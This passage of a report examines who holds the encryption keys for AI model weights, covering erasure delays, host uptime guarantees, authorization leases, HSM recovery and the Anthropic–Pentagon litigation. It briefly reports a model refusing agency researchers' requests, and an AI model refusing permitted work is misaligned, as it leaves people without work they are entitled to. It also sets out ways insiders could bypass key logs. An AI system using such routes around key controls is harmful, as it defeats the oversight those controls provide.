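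AWS deletes a key only after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, according to *deleting kms cmks*, a set of study notes on the service. The key is unusable during that time, so scheduling its deletion also blocks new loads of the weights. The account that owns the key can cancel the deletion, but the key stays disabled until someone enables it.

Google Cloud's *key states* recommends the default wait of 30 days before a key is destroyed, but allows anything from 24 hours to 120 days. Keys that accept only imported material can have no waiting period. The customer sets the duration when creating the key and can't change it afterwards. A developer that might want to erase a model within 24 hours therefore has to plan for this before uploading the weights.

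The key may still exist after the waiting period ends, since the host can have backups of it. NSA and CISA warn that final destruction may take several months. A developer that requires proof of erasure should ask for the date after which the host guarantees that it can't recover the key, which is much more informative than the date someone ordered the deletion.

With AWS's external key store, an agency that runs the key manager could make the stored weights unreadable without AWS's help by deleting the external key and all its backups.

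Cryptographic erasure fails if anyone can still reach the weights by another route:

- **A readable copy of the weights or data keys.** A running server has the weights in memory, and a technician may have saved a decrypted copy while fixing a fault.
- **Another wrapped copy of a data key.** The developer might have wrapped the same data keys under a second wrapping key, for use in another region or as a precaution against loss. Destroying the first wrapping key doesn't affect the second.
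- **A backup of the wrapping key.** A customer that imported its key normally keeps the original and can load it again.

The usage log can help find servers and services that still depend on a key, but it can also mislead. AWS records every cryptographic operation by default and lets customers look up when a key was last used. Its standard event history covers 90 days, and customers have to arrange storage for older records. If the log shows no use of the wrapping key in those 90 days, the key may be obsolete, or a server may have loaded the model four months ago and been answering questions ever since. Before destroying the key, the developer should ask the host which servers have the model in memory.

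### Which act fits which reason

The right response to a suspected theft depends on what the thief may have. If the thief has one employee's password, removing that employee's permission may be enough, and the agency's servers can still restart normally. If nobody knows whose account the thief used, disabling the key is better because it blocks everyone and is easy to reverse after a false alarm. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires a record of who disabled key release, why, what it affected, and the process for approving recovery.

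Destroying the key at this stage would usually be a mistake, because investigators may need it to examine the stored files. NSA and CISA advise organisations to take special care of keys needed to read encrypted forensic evidence. Destroying or rotating the wrapping key also doesn't disable a data key that the thief already has. The developer has to encrypt the weights again, and even this works only if the thief hasn't already copied the old files.

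If the thief broke into a server that had the model loaded, the host should isolate or shut down that server first, because its memory holds the readable weights. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the operator replace a virtual machine in an emergency without giving the operator readable keys. If the repair changes the measured software, the model stays down until somebody approves the new measurement.

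Destroying a key works best at the end of a contract. There is usually no emergency, so the host can unload the model and detach the disks before the developer withdraws permission to use the key and schedules its destruction. The waiting period gives the agency time to discover whether a forgotten system still needs the model. A developer that imported its key could also set it to expire on the last day of the contract, though a server already running would continue past that date. The agency should check beforehand that the key doesn't also protect a version of the model that the agency adapted and has a right to keep.

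The developer needs a separate wrapping key for each model version, because disabling a shared key to withdraw a flawed version would also stop the corrected one from loading. With separate keys, the host can load the corrected version, move users to it a few servers at a time, and unload the old one. The developer then disables the old key but keeps it for a while in case the correction turns out to be worse. NVIDIA likewise leaves the retirement of old keys to the model provider. If the flaw is too dangerous for a gradual replacement, the host has to shut down the old version and accept an interruption.

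The four acts are least suited to misuse, because misuse happens on a model that is already running. If one official is misusing the model, the agency can close that person's account and leave the key alone. If the developer believes that the agency as a whole is breaking the terms of use, disabling the key stops the agency from starting new servers, but existing servers keep answering the same requests. The developer would need a lease to stop those servers without the host's help, which is one reason an agency might refuse one.

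## Outages, lost keys and recovery

An authorization lease can also stop a server by accident. If the broker fails and is still down at the server's deadline, the server stops answering, just as it would after a revocation. An agency that accepts outside control over its keys therefore needs to know how often the key service might fail and who would fix it.

During an outage, the wrapping key still exists but servers can't reach it. The stored weights are unharmed, and servers can load them again once somebody repairs the fault. If every copy of the wrapping key is lost, nobody can unwrap the data keys, so the stored weights are as unreadable as if somebody had erased them on purpose.

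### Who can repair what

Whoever runs the equipment is usually responsible for preserving the keys. AWS stores several encrypted copies of the keys it generates and takes responsibility for preserving them. A customer that imports a key has to preserve its own copy, although AWS still runs the service. With a dedicated HSM or an external key store, the customer is responsible for both the key and the equipment.

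| Who controls the wrapping key | Who can end an outage | Who can recover from a lost key |
|---|---|---|
| Host, in its own key service | Host | Host, from its copies; otherwise the developer, with a new delivery of the weights |
| Developer or agency, with an imported key | Host | Whoever imported the key, from its own copy; otherwise the developer |
| Developer, with its own key manager | Developer, except for faults in the host's part | Developer, from a backup or with a new delivery |
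| Agency, with its own key manager or dedicated HSM | Agency, except for faults in the host's part | Agency, from a backup; otherwise the developer |

AWS advises customers choosing between a dedicated HSM and an external key store to take the HSM, because its connection to the key service stays inside AWS's network. AWS says it can't troubleshoot the path to an outside proxy. An agency with an external key manager therefore needs its own engineers on call.

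Because the developer keeps the original weights, losing a wrapping key cuts off the agency's service but doesn't destroy the model. If the developer is willing to send a new copy, transferring a terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. Approvals would probably take much longer, especially if somebody had to carry disks into an air-gapped region and have them inspected.

An agency that has adapted the model with its own data could lose more. If the lost key protected the only copy of the adapted weights, the agency would have to train that version again.

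If a wrapping key is lost but a running server still has the data keys in memory, an engineer could wrap them under a new wrapping key and save the stored files. Operators who discover that a key is missing should therefore avoid restarting anything until they have checked for data keys in memory. Recovering the keys this way is harder in a protected environment, because the approved program would need a function for exporting keys, which a thief could also use.

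Hosts also try to prevent accidental loss. Microsoft keeps a deleted key in its Managed HSM service recoverable for 7 to 90 days, with 90 as the default. If the customer turns on purge protection, nobody, including Microsoft, can shorten that period. An agency worried about mistakes would want this protection, but a developer that might need to erase its weights quickly would not.

### What the hosts guarantee

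The large hosts publish monthly uptime targets for their key services. AWS's *Key Management Service (KMS) Service Level Agreement* (2022) sets a target of 99.999% for the standard key service, including imported keys, but excludes CloudHSM and external key stores. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service and Cloud HSM Service Level Agreement (SLA)* sets a higher target for requests from service accounts (identities for software) than for requests directly from a customer's application. Google Cloud covers outside keys separately in its *Cloud External Key Manager Service Level Agreement (SLA)*. Microsoft (2025) covers its key services in its *Service Level Agreement for Microsoft Online Services*.

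| Host | Product | Monthly uptime target | Downtime in a year at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Standard key store, including imported keys | 99.999% | 5 minutes |
| AWS | CloudHSM and external key stores | None | No limit |
| Google | Cloud KMS and Cloud HSM, requests from service accounts | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| Google | Cloud KMS and Cloud HSM, direct requests | 99.95% | 4 hours 23 minutes |
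| Google | Cloud External Key Manager | 99.9% | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| Microsoft | Key Vault | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| Microsoft | Managed HSM in one region | 99.9% | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| Microsoft | Managed HSM copied to a second region | 99.99% | 53 minutes |

At all three hosts, the products that give customers more control have weaker guarantees or none. Microsoft's two services show one reason. Key Vault is a shared service that runs across several separate groups of data centres in regions that have them. A Managed HSM belongs to one customer and consists of three partitions on separate racks in a single data centre, so the keys become unavailable if that data centre fails.

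Google's 99.9% uptime figure for outside keys mainly covers Google's side of the connection, which is probably the more reliable side. Google may record errors in communicating with the customer's key manager under a code that doesn't count as downtime.

To load a model through an external key store, a server needs both the host's key service and the outside manager to be working. A year has 8,760 hours, and AWS's 99.999% would allow about 5 minutes of downtime. If the outside manager works 99.9% of the time and the two fail independently, the expected total is

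8,760 × (1 − 0.99999 × 0.999) ≈ 8.85 hours.

About 99% of that comes from the outside manager, so a better host would make almost no difference. An agency that wants fewer interruptions has to improve the manager, for example by running a second one in another building. The total isn't guaranteed, because AWS excludes outages that result from using an external key store.

The guarantees also provide little compensation. If monthly availability falls between 99.0% and 99.999%, AWS credits the customer 10% of what it paid for the key service in that region. AWS issues credits only above one dollar, so a customer with a monthly key bill of $10 or less would get nothing. Loading weights takes so few requests that some model deployments could have bills that small.

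The rules for counting downtime favor customers who send requests often. AWS treats any five-minute interval without a request as fully available. Google counts downtime only if, over at least five consecutive minutes, there are at least ten valid requests and more than 10% of requests fail. If a server made one request that failed and did not retry, the agency would have no downtime to claim from Google, even if it then had no model for the rest of the day.

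### Two outages that stopped new servers

Since a loaded model no longer needs its data keys, its users may not notice an outage of the key service until a server restarts. If an operator patches and restarts all of a model's servers while the key service is down, none of them can unwrap its data keys, and the whole model goes offline. Operators can reduce this risk by restarting a few servers at a time and checking that each has loaded the weights before continuing.

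A large AWS outage in October 2025 followed a similar pattern, though AWS did not attribute it to keys. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), it began in a commercial region at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October, after an automated system left an empty address record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, but new ones failed to launch for hours, and launches didn't fully return to normal until 1:50 PM on 20 October.

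The outage also affected identity systems. AWS's Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials, had errors until 1:19 AM and again from 8:31 to 9:59 AM. Some customers couldn't sign in to the AWS console until 1:25 AM. AWS's account of the outage doesn't mention its key service, so it isn't evidence that requests for keys failed. But an identity system failure can block access to keys even when the key service is working, because a server has to prove its identity before the service will unwrap a key for it. It can also prevent an administrator from revoking a key, since that usually requires signing in.

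The outage continued after AWS fixed the original fault. AWS uses internal leases to track its physical servers, and many expired while the database was unreachable. When the database recovered at 2:25 AM, the management system tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out, which added more work to the queue. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming work, restarted parts of the system, and restored all the leases by 5:28 AM.

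Authorization leases for a model are a different kind of lease, but a broker could collapse in the same way if thousands of servers tried to renew at once after an outage. Microsoft's *Reliability in Azure Key Vault* recommends that customers' software wait longer after each failed attempt. A developer could also add a random delay for each server and test the broker with every server renewing at once.

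In Amazon Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service, credentials expired on some machines, and an automated system tried to replace them. The replacements couldn't launch, so the affected clusters stayed unavailable. AWS finished restoring the clusters at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after it had repaired the database. An agency should make sure its automation doesn't discard a server with loaded weights over an expired credential, at least until a replacement is running.

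Microsoft had a partly similar outage a few months later. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), customers in multiple regions may have been unable to deploy or scale virtual machines between 2 and 3 February. Singal reported in *Network World* that a policy change applied by mistake had blocked access to packages that virtual machines needed. A related fault then disrupted managed identities in two US regions for almost six hours. Managed identities let software on Azure authenticate without a stored password, and Microsoft said that workloads relying on them may have failed to do so. Any server that uses a managed identity to reach a key service therefore depends on a second system, which can fail even when the key service is working.

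### How long a lease should last

How many running servers a broker outage stops depends on the length of their leases and on how early they renew them.

Suppose every server has a 24-hour lease and renews it only at expiry, with expiry times spread evenly around the clock. An 8-hour outage stops the third of the servers whose leases expire during it. If servers renew after 12 hours instead, each has at least 12 hours left when the outage begins, so none of them stops.

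More generally, let L be the length of the lease, R the time between renewals and D the length of the outage. When the outage begins, each server has between L − R and L hours left. The share that stops is

(D − (L − R)) / R,

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. The table applies this to several leases, ignoring the short delay before a revocation takes effect.

| Lease | Renewal | Servers stopped by an 8-hour outage | Longest outage that stops none | Longest wait after a revocation |
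|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Every 2 hours | All | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 hours | Every 6 hours | A third | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | At expiry | A third | None | 24 hours |
| 24 hours | Every 12 hours | None | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 24 hours | Every hour | None | 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | Every day | None | 6 days | 7 days |

Renewing a lease before it expires is a simple improvement. A 12-hour lease renewed halfway through is as likely to survive an 8-hour outage as a 24-hour lease renewed at expiry, and it halves the longest wait for a revocation to take full effect. Once servers renew frequently, however, only a longer lease lets them survive a longer outage. Each hour added to the lease gives the agency another hour of protection but makes the developer wait up to an hour longer for a revocation to take full effect.

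The developer and the agency could settle this by agreeing on the longest outage they want the model to survive, then choosing the shortest lease that covers it. Planning for eight hours might be too optimistic, since the AWS event lasted about 14.5 hours. A broker outage of that length would stop about a fifth of the servers on 24-hour leases if they renewed every 12 hours, and none if they renewed every hour.

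A lease of any length protects only servers that keep running, because one that crashes during the outage has to obtain its data keys again.

### Copying keys to a second region

A second copy of the key in another region lets new servers start there when the first region fails. Microsoft sells this as an option for Managed HSM, and it doubles the price of the HSM. According to Microsoft's *Enable multi-region replication on Azure Key Vault Managed HSM*, both regions handle requests, and traffic moves automatically if one fails. The agency also needs a copy of the encrypted weights and enough accelerators in the second region, which would probably cost far more than the keys.

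Copying a key to a second region gives an attacker another place to obtain it. Microsoft also copies roles and permissions, so anyone who gains permission to use the key in one region soon has that permission in both.

Revocation also becomes less certain, because a change to a key or role can take up to six minutes to reach the other region. During that time, a server there might still obtain its data keys after an administrator has disabled the wrapping key. Microsoft warns that if the first region fails during those six minutes, the change may never arrive. An administrator who revokes a key shortly before an outage should check that the surviving region has also disabled it.

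With Key Vault, Microsoft copies most vaults to a paired region but decides for itself when to switch over, which may take several hours. After the switch, the vault is read-only. It can still unwrap data keys, so servers can load the model, but customers can't change its access policies, and Microsoft doesn't list disabling a key among the permitted operations. If an attacker was using a stolen account at the time, the administrator would have to block that account in the identity system instead.

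AWS runs its key service separately in each region and says a fault in one region can't affect the service in another. Its external key stores don't support keys shared between regions. A developer could get around this by wrapping every data key twice, under a separate wrapping key for each region.

### HSM backups that need several officers

A backup can restore the wrapping key even if every HSM that held it is destroyed. The owner can require several officers to take part in a recovery, so that one dishonest employee can't use the backup alone.

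Microsoft's Managed HSM uses a "security domain" for recovery, an encrypted file containing the credentials needed to rebuild the HSM. The customer chooses several officers, each with a private key, and sets how many of them must cooperate to open the file. Microsoft recommends having at least three officers and storing their keys offline, on separate devices in different places. To recover, the required number of officers open the security domain for a new HSM, and the customer restores a recent backup onto it.

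The customer has to prepare all of this before a disaster. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* warns that disaster recovery is impossible without the security domain and that Microsoft can't recover the file. The customer also has to arrange backups, because the service doesn't schedule them. The rebuilt HSM has a new name and network address, and servers will keep trying to connect to the old HSM until somebody updates their settings. An agency should practise the whole procedure, including loading a model at the end.

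The same procedure gives a group of officers a way to obtain the key. If enough of them conspired and had the security domain and a backup, they could rebuild the HSM in another account and use the wrapping key there, and the original HSM's log wouldn't record it. If they also had a copy of the encrypted weights, they could decrypt the model.

Restoring a backup can also reverse decisions made after it. According to Microsoft, a restored HSM has the keys and role assignments that existed when the customer made the backup. An employee who lost access last week could regain it if the customer restored a backup from last month. Microsoft also says the security domain allows recovery of an HSM the customer deleted, even after the retention period has expired, so it could undo a cryptographic erasure.

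Key Vault's backups are less portable. A customer can restore them only within the same Azure subscription and geographic area, and nobody can decrypt them outside Azure. These limits make a backup less useful to a thief, but also to an agency that wants to move to another host.

### Emergency keys in a safe

A simpler precaution is to keep a copy of the wrapping key on a device in a sealed container, locked in a safe. A customer that imported its key already needs to keep a copy. The seal shows whether anyone has opened the container, and the parties can agree in advance on what counts as an emergency that justifies opening it.

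An emergency key kept in a safe works when the ordinary key service and its identity system are both unavailable, but because it doesn't depend on them, it also bypasses their controls. Somebody with the emergency key and the encrypted weights could decrypt the model without a permission check, attestation or an entry in the usage log. If the agency has the safe and the host has the encrypted files, neither can decrypt the model alone, although an agency that runs the model in its own building has both.

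A safer version puts the emergency key in an HSM that releases data keys only to approved software. It costs more and could fail along with the equipment it is supposed to replace, for example if the attestation system breaks. An agency that chooses a plain copy should at least inspect the seal regularly. If anyone could have copied the data keys during an emergency, the developer has to re-encrypt the weights afterwards.

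### A local broker for disconnected sites

A ship or a remote base may lose its outside connection for weeks, and an air-gapped site never has one. A local broker, with its own HSM and key-release policy, lets servers there restart and renew their leases without outside contact. Each site needs at least two brokers on separate equipment, because a single broken device could otherwise stop every server from loading the model.

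A local broker puts the means to unlock the weights where the developer can't monitor it. People at the site have the encrypted files, the servers and unlimited time to attack the HSM. If the developer discovers a flaw in its approved software, the local broker will keep releasing keys to that software until someone delivers a new policy.

The developer could limit this by making the broker's authority expire, perhaps after 30 days, unless a courier brings a signed renewal. If a courier comes every 10 days, the site can continue for at least 20 days after a missed delivery. A revocation, however, could take up to 30 days to stop new key releases, and servers that renewed their leases just before the broker's authority expired would run for up to one more lease.

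## Coercion and refusal by the developer, the host or the government

A broker failure or a lost key cuts off access to a model by accident. A key holder can also cut off access deliberately, and someone with power over the key holder can force it to act against its wishes.

A key holder might be forced to hand over its key, use it for somebody else, or withhold it, and it might also withhold the key by choice. Handing it over does the most lasting damage. Anyone who receives the wrapping key from the earlier example can unwrap all 20 data keys and decrypt every copy of the weights they can find, and the holder's log won't record any of it. A holder that only has to use its key keeps more control because it can log each request and stop when the order expires, but it can't take back data keys it has already released.

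An HSM that never exports its keys protects the holder from having to hand one over, because the holder has no readable copy. A court can still order the holder to use the HSM, and police can seize the device along with its operators' passwords.

If the holder withholds a key, whether by choice or under compulsion, the next attempt to load the model fails, and a model that is already running continues unless it has an authorization lease. The agency can bargain with a developer that objects to a contract term, but a developer that has to obey a court order or a sanctions law can't give way even if it wants to.

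A developer or host that expects pressure might prefer not to hold a key, because nobody can force it to use a key it doesn't have.

### When one party holds the only key

A developer with the only key can refuse to unlock the model for an agency, perhaps because it objects to how the agency uses the model. The developer's own government might forbid it to supply a foreign customer, or order it to keep unlocking a model that the developer wants to withdraw. The key doesn't protect the weights from anyone who can coerce the developer, because the developer also has the unencrypted originals, which a government could demand. A government with the unencrypted weights could run them wherever it liked and try to train away any behaviour it disliked.

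The host controls the servers, so it can refuse to run a model no matter who holds the key. Holding the key adds little to this power, but it makes the host a much better target for coercion. An investigator with a valid order, or a criminal who can coerce the right employee, could get the encrypted files, the key and a running server from one company. This could expose the developer's weights and any of the agency's prompts that the host stores under its own keys.

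Hosts sometimes refuse governments. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The Guardian also reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere. An agency that lost access to a frontier model this way could also move its own files, but it couldn't move the model because it would have no readable copy of the weights.

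If an agency holds the only key, the developer's risk is that the agency keeps approving loads of the model after the contract has ended, not that the developer loses the model. The developer could ask a court to stop a private customer from doing this, but patent and copyright owners can generally sue the US government only for money. It is also unsettled whether patents or copyrights cover model weights.

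Presidents and ministers can also order agencies to stop using a model that works well. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes that dispute, relying largely on facts that neither side contested. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

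In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

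Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to prioritise defence orders.

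Unlike the designation, which would make the government refuse Anthropic's products, the Defense Production Act would force Anthropic to supply them. If Anthropic had held a key, an order under the Act could presumably have required it to keep unlocking the weights. It is less clear whether the Act could have required Anthropic to train a version of Claude without its usual refusals, since that would arguably be a new product. Hegseth chose the designation, so nobody had to settle that question.

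Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic, and that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

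Other agencies began cutting Claude off the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the Department of Homeland Security's leaders gave instructions to block it at the firewall. The agencies needed no encryption key to stop their own staff from reaching the model.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company received notice the next day. Anthropic challenged both designations in court. It argued in part that the Pentagon required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using the model, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

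### No kill switch, and no way to log in

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines.

He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Lin noted that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

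Two Anthropic officials, its chief science officer and its head of public sector, described under oath what the company could do:

- It provides a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and afterwards can't access, alter or shut down that copy.
- A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.
- The Pentagon and the cloud hosts test each new model before approving it for use. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.
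- Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard that produces them can't intervene.
- The usage policy is only a contractual promise, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

The witnesses worked for Anthropic, but the government held the deployed systems, was auditing them for malicious changes, and produced nothing to contradict the witnesses. It also changed its position. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk in model updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access wasn't the Pentagon's "true concern".

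Lin concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". She didn't discuss who held the encryption keys, but her finding suggests that Anthropic didn't control the wrapping key, because the company could have used that key to stop a restarted server from loading the model.

### Why two courts reached opposite results

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read it as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had insisted on its restrictions openly, and she found no basis for expecting it to turn to sabotage.

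She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's own behaviour helped persuade her. Hegseth had brought up the Defense Production Act, which treats a supplier as essential, three days before announcing that Anthropic was a danger. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei saying they were "very close" to a deal.

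Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests every new version of a model and decides when to deploy it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position in this case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the judge gave too little weight to the practical uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The objection has some force even if Anthropic can't log in. An officer planning an operation wants to know that the model will do the task, and cares little whether a refusal comes from a remote command or from training.

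That kind of uncertainty mattered more in the second case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) declined to suspend the designation under that Act while it considered the case. The judges noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, which has built-in safeguards. They told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery.

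On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion 2–1 in No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The Act covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product to deny its function. Katsas held that no bad motive is needed, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Since Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain uses, he considered manipulation in this sense a certainty, not just a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

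The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using AI systems that are "trapped in amber", so it didn't need to find that Anthropic had a kill switch. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this reasoning holds even if Anthropic can't reach a model after deployment.

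The two courts drew different conclusions from the same incidents. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The majority thought a refusal of this kind helped make it reasonable to fear another during a military operation. Lin described a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem, and she saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

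The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought manipulation meant deceptive and subversive acts, because the statute mentions it alongside sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. She didn't think it covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

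The D.C. Circuit said that it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute she applied. Both decisions can therefore stand. For now, her injunction still blocks the designation under § 3252, while the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the other Act. The Pentagon had set a deadline of 30 September for ending all its work involving Anthropic.

#### The petition for a rehearing

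On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats.

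The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the majority's reading of the statute could change, so developers shouldn't treat it as settled.

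### What different key custody would have changed

The table compares four arrangements the Pentagon and Anthropic could have used for Claude. The evidence suggests the host held the key in practice, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

| Who holds the wrapping key | Could Anthropic stop the deployed version? | Could the Pentagon keep it without Anthropic's help? | Who trains the next version? |
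|---|---|---|---|
| Host | No | Yes, if the host cooperates | Anthropic |
| Pentagon | No | Yes, if the host cooperates | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, without a lease | Only new loads | Until the servers restart | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, with a lease | Yes, once the lease expires | No | Anthropic |

If the Pentagon had held the key, it could have been more confident that its existing copy of Claude would load, and it could have kept an old version in reserve in case a new one behaved worse. But the old version would still have refused whatever Anthropic had trained it to refuse, and it would have fallen behind newer models within months. Whoever held the keys, the Pentagon would have depended on Anthropic to train and deliver a better model, and this dependence concerned the majority.

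Attestation doesn't help much with this either. It can show that a server loaded exactly the file the Pentagon approved, but the Pentagon has to test the model to find out how it behaves.

A 24-hour lease on every server, held by Anthropic, would have changed far more. Anthropic could have stopped renewing the leases when Hegseth's deadline passed on 27 February, and the last server would have stopped running Claude about a day later. Michael's warning that the company could disable Claude during an operation would then have been accurate.

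Lin could no longer have said that the Pentagon misunderstood the technology. Anthropic might still have won in her court, because a lease that both sides had openly agreed to isn't covert sabotage. Its position would probably have been worse in the D.C. Circuit, because if training a model to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating its function, switching off the whole model seems an even clearer example.

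A lease would also have put Anthropic under more pressure. Trump demanded the company's help during the phase-out, and he would surely have expected it to keep renewing the lease. The government could have sought an order under the Defense Production Act to compel renewal. Without a lease, Anthropic had no way to shut off the model, so there was no dispute over whether it should.

A lease would also have been a poor fit for the two restrictions Anthropic wanted to protect. Both concern particular uses of Claude, but ending a lease would stop every use at once, including intelligence analysis that Anthropic was happy to support. Without access to the prompts, the company would have had to learn of violations from a news report or a worried contractor, and then decide whether to cut off the whole department.

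### How the CLOUD Act applies to a key holder

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over a supplier's terms. Criminal investigators, by contrast, usually want a copy of someone's data, and what they can get depends partly on who holds the encryption key.

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft refused to give US investigators emails it stored in Ireland. The Act requires a provider of communication or remote computing services to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in another country. Investigators still need a warrant or other legal order, as they would for data inside the United States.

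An agency's stored prompts fit the Act's terms fairly easily because they are content that the provider keeps for a customer. Weights that a host stores for a developer may fit too, although Congress was thinking of emails and similar records.

If the host manages the key, it controls both the encrypted files and the means to read them, so it has little basis for claiming that it can only produce unreadable data. With a customer-managed key, the host could argue that the customer hasn't given it permission to decrypt the files for investigators. An investigator might respond that the host wrote the software and runs the HSMs, so it has control in practice. The host has a much stronger argument with an external key store, because it has never had the external key. The US Justice Department said in a 2019 white paper that the CLOUD Act creates no new power to make providers decrypt data.

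Investigators can also serve a separate order on whoever has the key. If the model is running outside a protected environment, the host may be able to supply the weights from the server's memory.

### Lavabit and other demands for keys

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. In June 2013, the FBI obtained an order to collect data about the communications of one user, widely reported to be Edward Snowden. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted. The government then demanded the private encryption keys that protected traffic between the service and all its users.

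Levison offered to collect the one account's data himself and give it to the government for a fee, which would have let him keep the keys. The government rejected the offer. When a judge ordered him to hand over the keys, he supplied an 11-page printout in tiny type, which the government called illegible. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He complied after two days and closed the service.

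An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, but mainly because Levison hadn't raised his objections properly in the lower court. It never decided whether the government may demand a key that exposes every user to investigate one person. A developer can limit that exposure by using a separate wrapping key for each agency, so that surrendering the key for one deployment doesn't expose the others. Keeping the keys in HSMs that block export would also have helped Levison argue for his own proposal, because he couldn't have printed the key.

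Forbes reported in January 2026 that Microsoft had given the FBI recovery keys for three encrypted laptops in a fraud investigation in Guam. The keys were backed up on Microsoft's servers, and the company said it provides such keys when it receives a valid legal order. Although these keys were for personal computers rather than a cloud key service, the case shows that a large host will hand over a customer's key if the law requires it and the host has a readable copy.

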